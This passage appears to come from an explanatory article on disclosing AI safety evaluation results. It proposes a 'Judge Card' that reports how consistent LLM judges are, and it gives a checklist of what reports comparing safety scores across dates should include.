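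Publishing two scores would let a company advertise whichever is higher. To prevent this, it could announce before scoring which one will be the headline figure. The old score may also contain known mistakes, but readers can allow for those if the company describes them.

### What a safety report should disclose

To improve disclosure, Weng and colleagues propose a "Judge Card" that reports how often a judge's verdicts change after a harmless rewording, whether they change in the right direction when the policy changes, and how many of the changes affect clear cases. It also lists the model version, the number of reruns and how testers handle unreadable output. For Gemini 3 Flash, counting unreadable verdicts as changed raised the rate of change after harmless rewordings from 7.6% to 26.6% above the baseline.

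The card combines the main results into one score using weights the researchers chose, so the separate figures are more informative. Each card also applies to only one policy. GPT-5.4-mini was the steadiest of the four main judges under one policy and the least steady under another.

*Toward AI epidemiology* (2025) recommends recording which policy version was in force when someone scored each interaction. Later analysts can then at least tell which scores were based on the same rules.

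A report that compares safety scores from two dates should include:

- the versions of the prompts, taxonomy, policy and judge used on each date, and what changed between them
- the number of prompts and safe responses in each category, as well as the percentages
- the pooled rate on the prompts that appear in both versions
- a transition table for the same stored responses, with the number of safe responses among those that moved
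- partial answers as a separate count, as *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* also recommends
- every excluded or unreadable response, and the score if all of them counted as unsafe
- the judge's rates of missed harm and false alarms for each system, as Chouldechova and colleagues recommend, and how often it contradicts itself
- whether the developer scored the older model again or copied its earlier result
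- scores under both the old and the new scheme during the overlap period
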